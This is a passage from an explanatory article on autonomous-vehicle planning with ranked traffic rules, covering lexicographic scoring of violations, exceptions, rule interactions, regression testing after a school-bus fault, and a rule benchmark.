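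Halder and colleagues round each violation to a whole number and place the numbers side by side, with the most important rule on the left. If the digits were decimal, a path with violations of 0, 2 and 7 would score 027, and one with 1, 0 and 3 would score 103. The planner then only has to find the path with the lowest score. Rounding also makes tiny differences count as ties, so the extra centimetre no longer determines which path is chosen. Their numerical experiments show that a computer can apply a ranking, but not that the ranking is right.

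A ranking of traffic rules may also be applied too late to prevent a violation. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that legally starts to overtake a long lorry, then reaches a no-overtaking sign before it can move back. By then, every option may break a rule. The car can use a hierarchy to choose which rule to break, but a planner that looks further ahead, or a map that includes the sign, could avoid the conflict.

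Priorities can also depend on the situation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys methods that give each traffic rule layers of exceptions, so that software can distinguish a justified violation from an ordinary one. This resolves some conflicts, but the car has to recognise more conditions. At the school bus, wrongly applying an exception could be worse than having no exceptions at all.

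### When a new rule changes an old one

Each added rule can interact with every existing rule. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, which make 300 pairs, and a 26th would add 25 more. Conflicts can also involve three or more rules. The number of rules is also a poor guide to how much they cover. Two of the 25, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that the software never counts as violated, and at least two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded human path rather than safety.

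The interaction can also occur without a new rule. Waymo's school-bus violations began when a change to its predictions triggered older software for keeping clear of priority vehicles. The usual defence is *regression testing*, repeating old tests after every change to check that the car still passes them. The tests should cover situations the car already handled correctly as well as past failures, because a change can break correct behaviour or undo an earlier fix.

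Testing rare interactions requires many variations of the same scene. If a fault affects one school-bus stop in 100, a test with 20 stops has only about an 18% chance of revealing it. The stops also have to differ in ways that matter, such as the bus's position, the traffic behind and how long the car waits.

*ScenicRules* (2026) is a benchmark suited to this kind of testing. It checks driving software against ranked groups of rules on safety, road use and passenger comfort, and the ranking can change with the situation. A developer could run it before and after an update and look for new violations, even if the total score improved. The results would be good evidence about the scenes in the benchmark, but the test would miss any interaction those scenes don't trigger, and that interaction would still reach the road.
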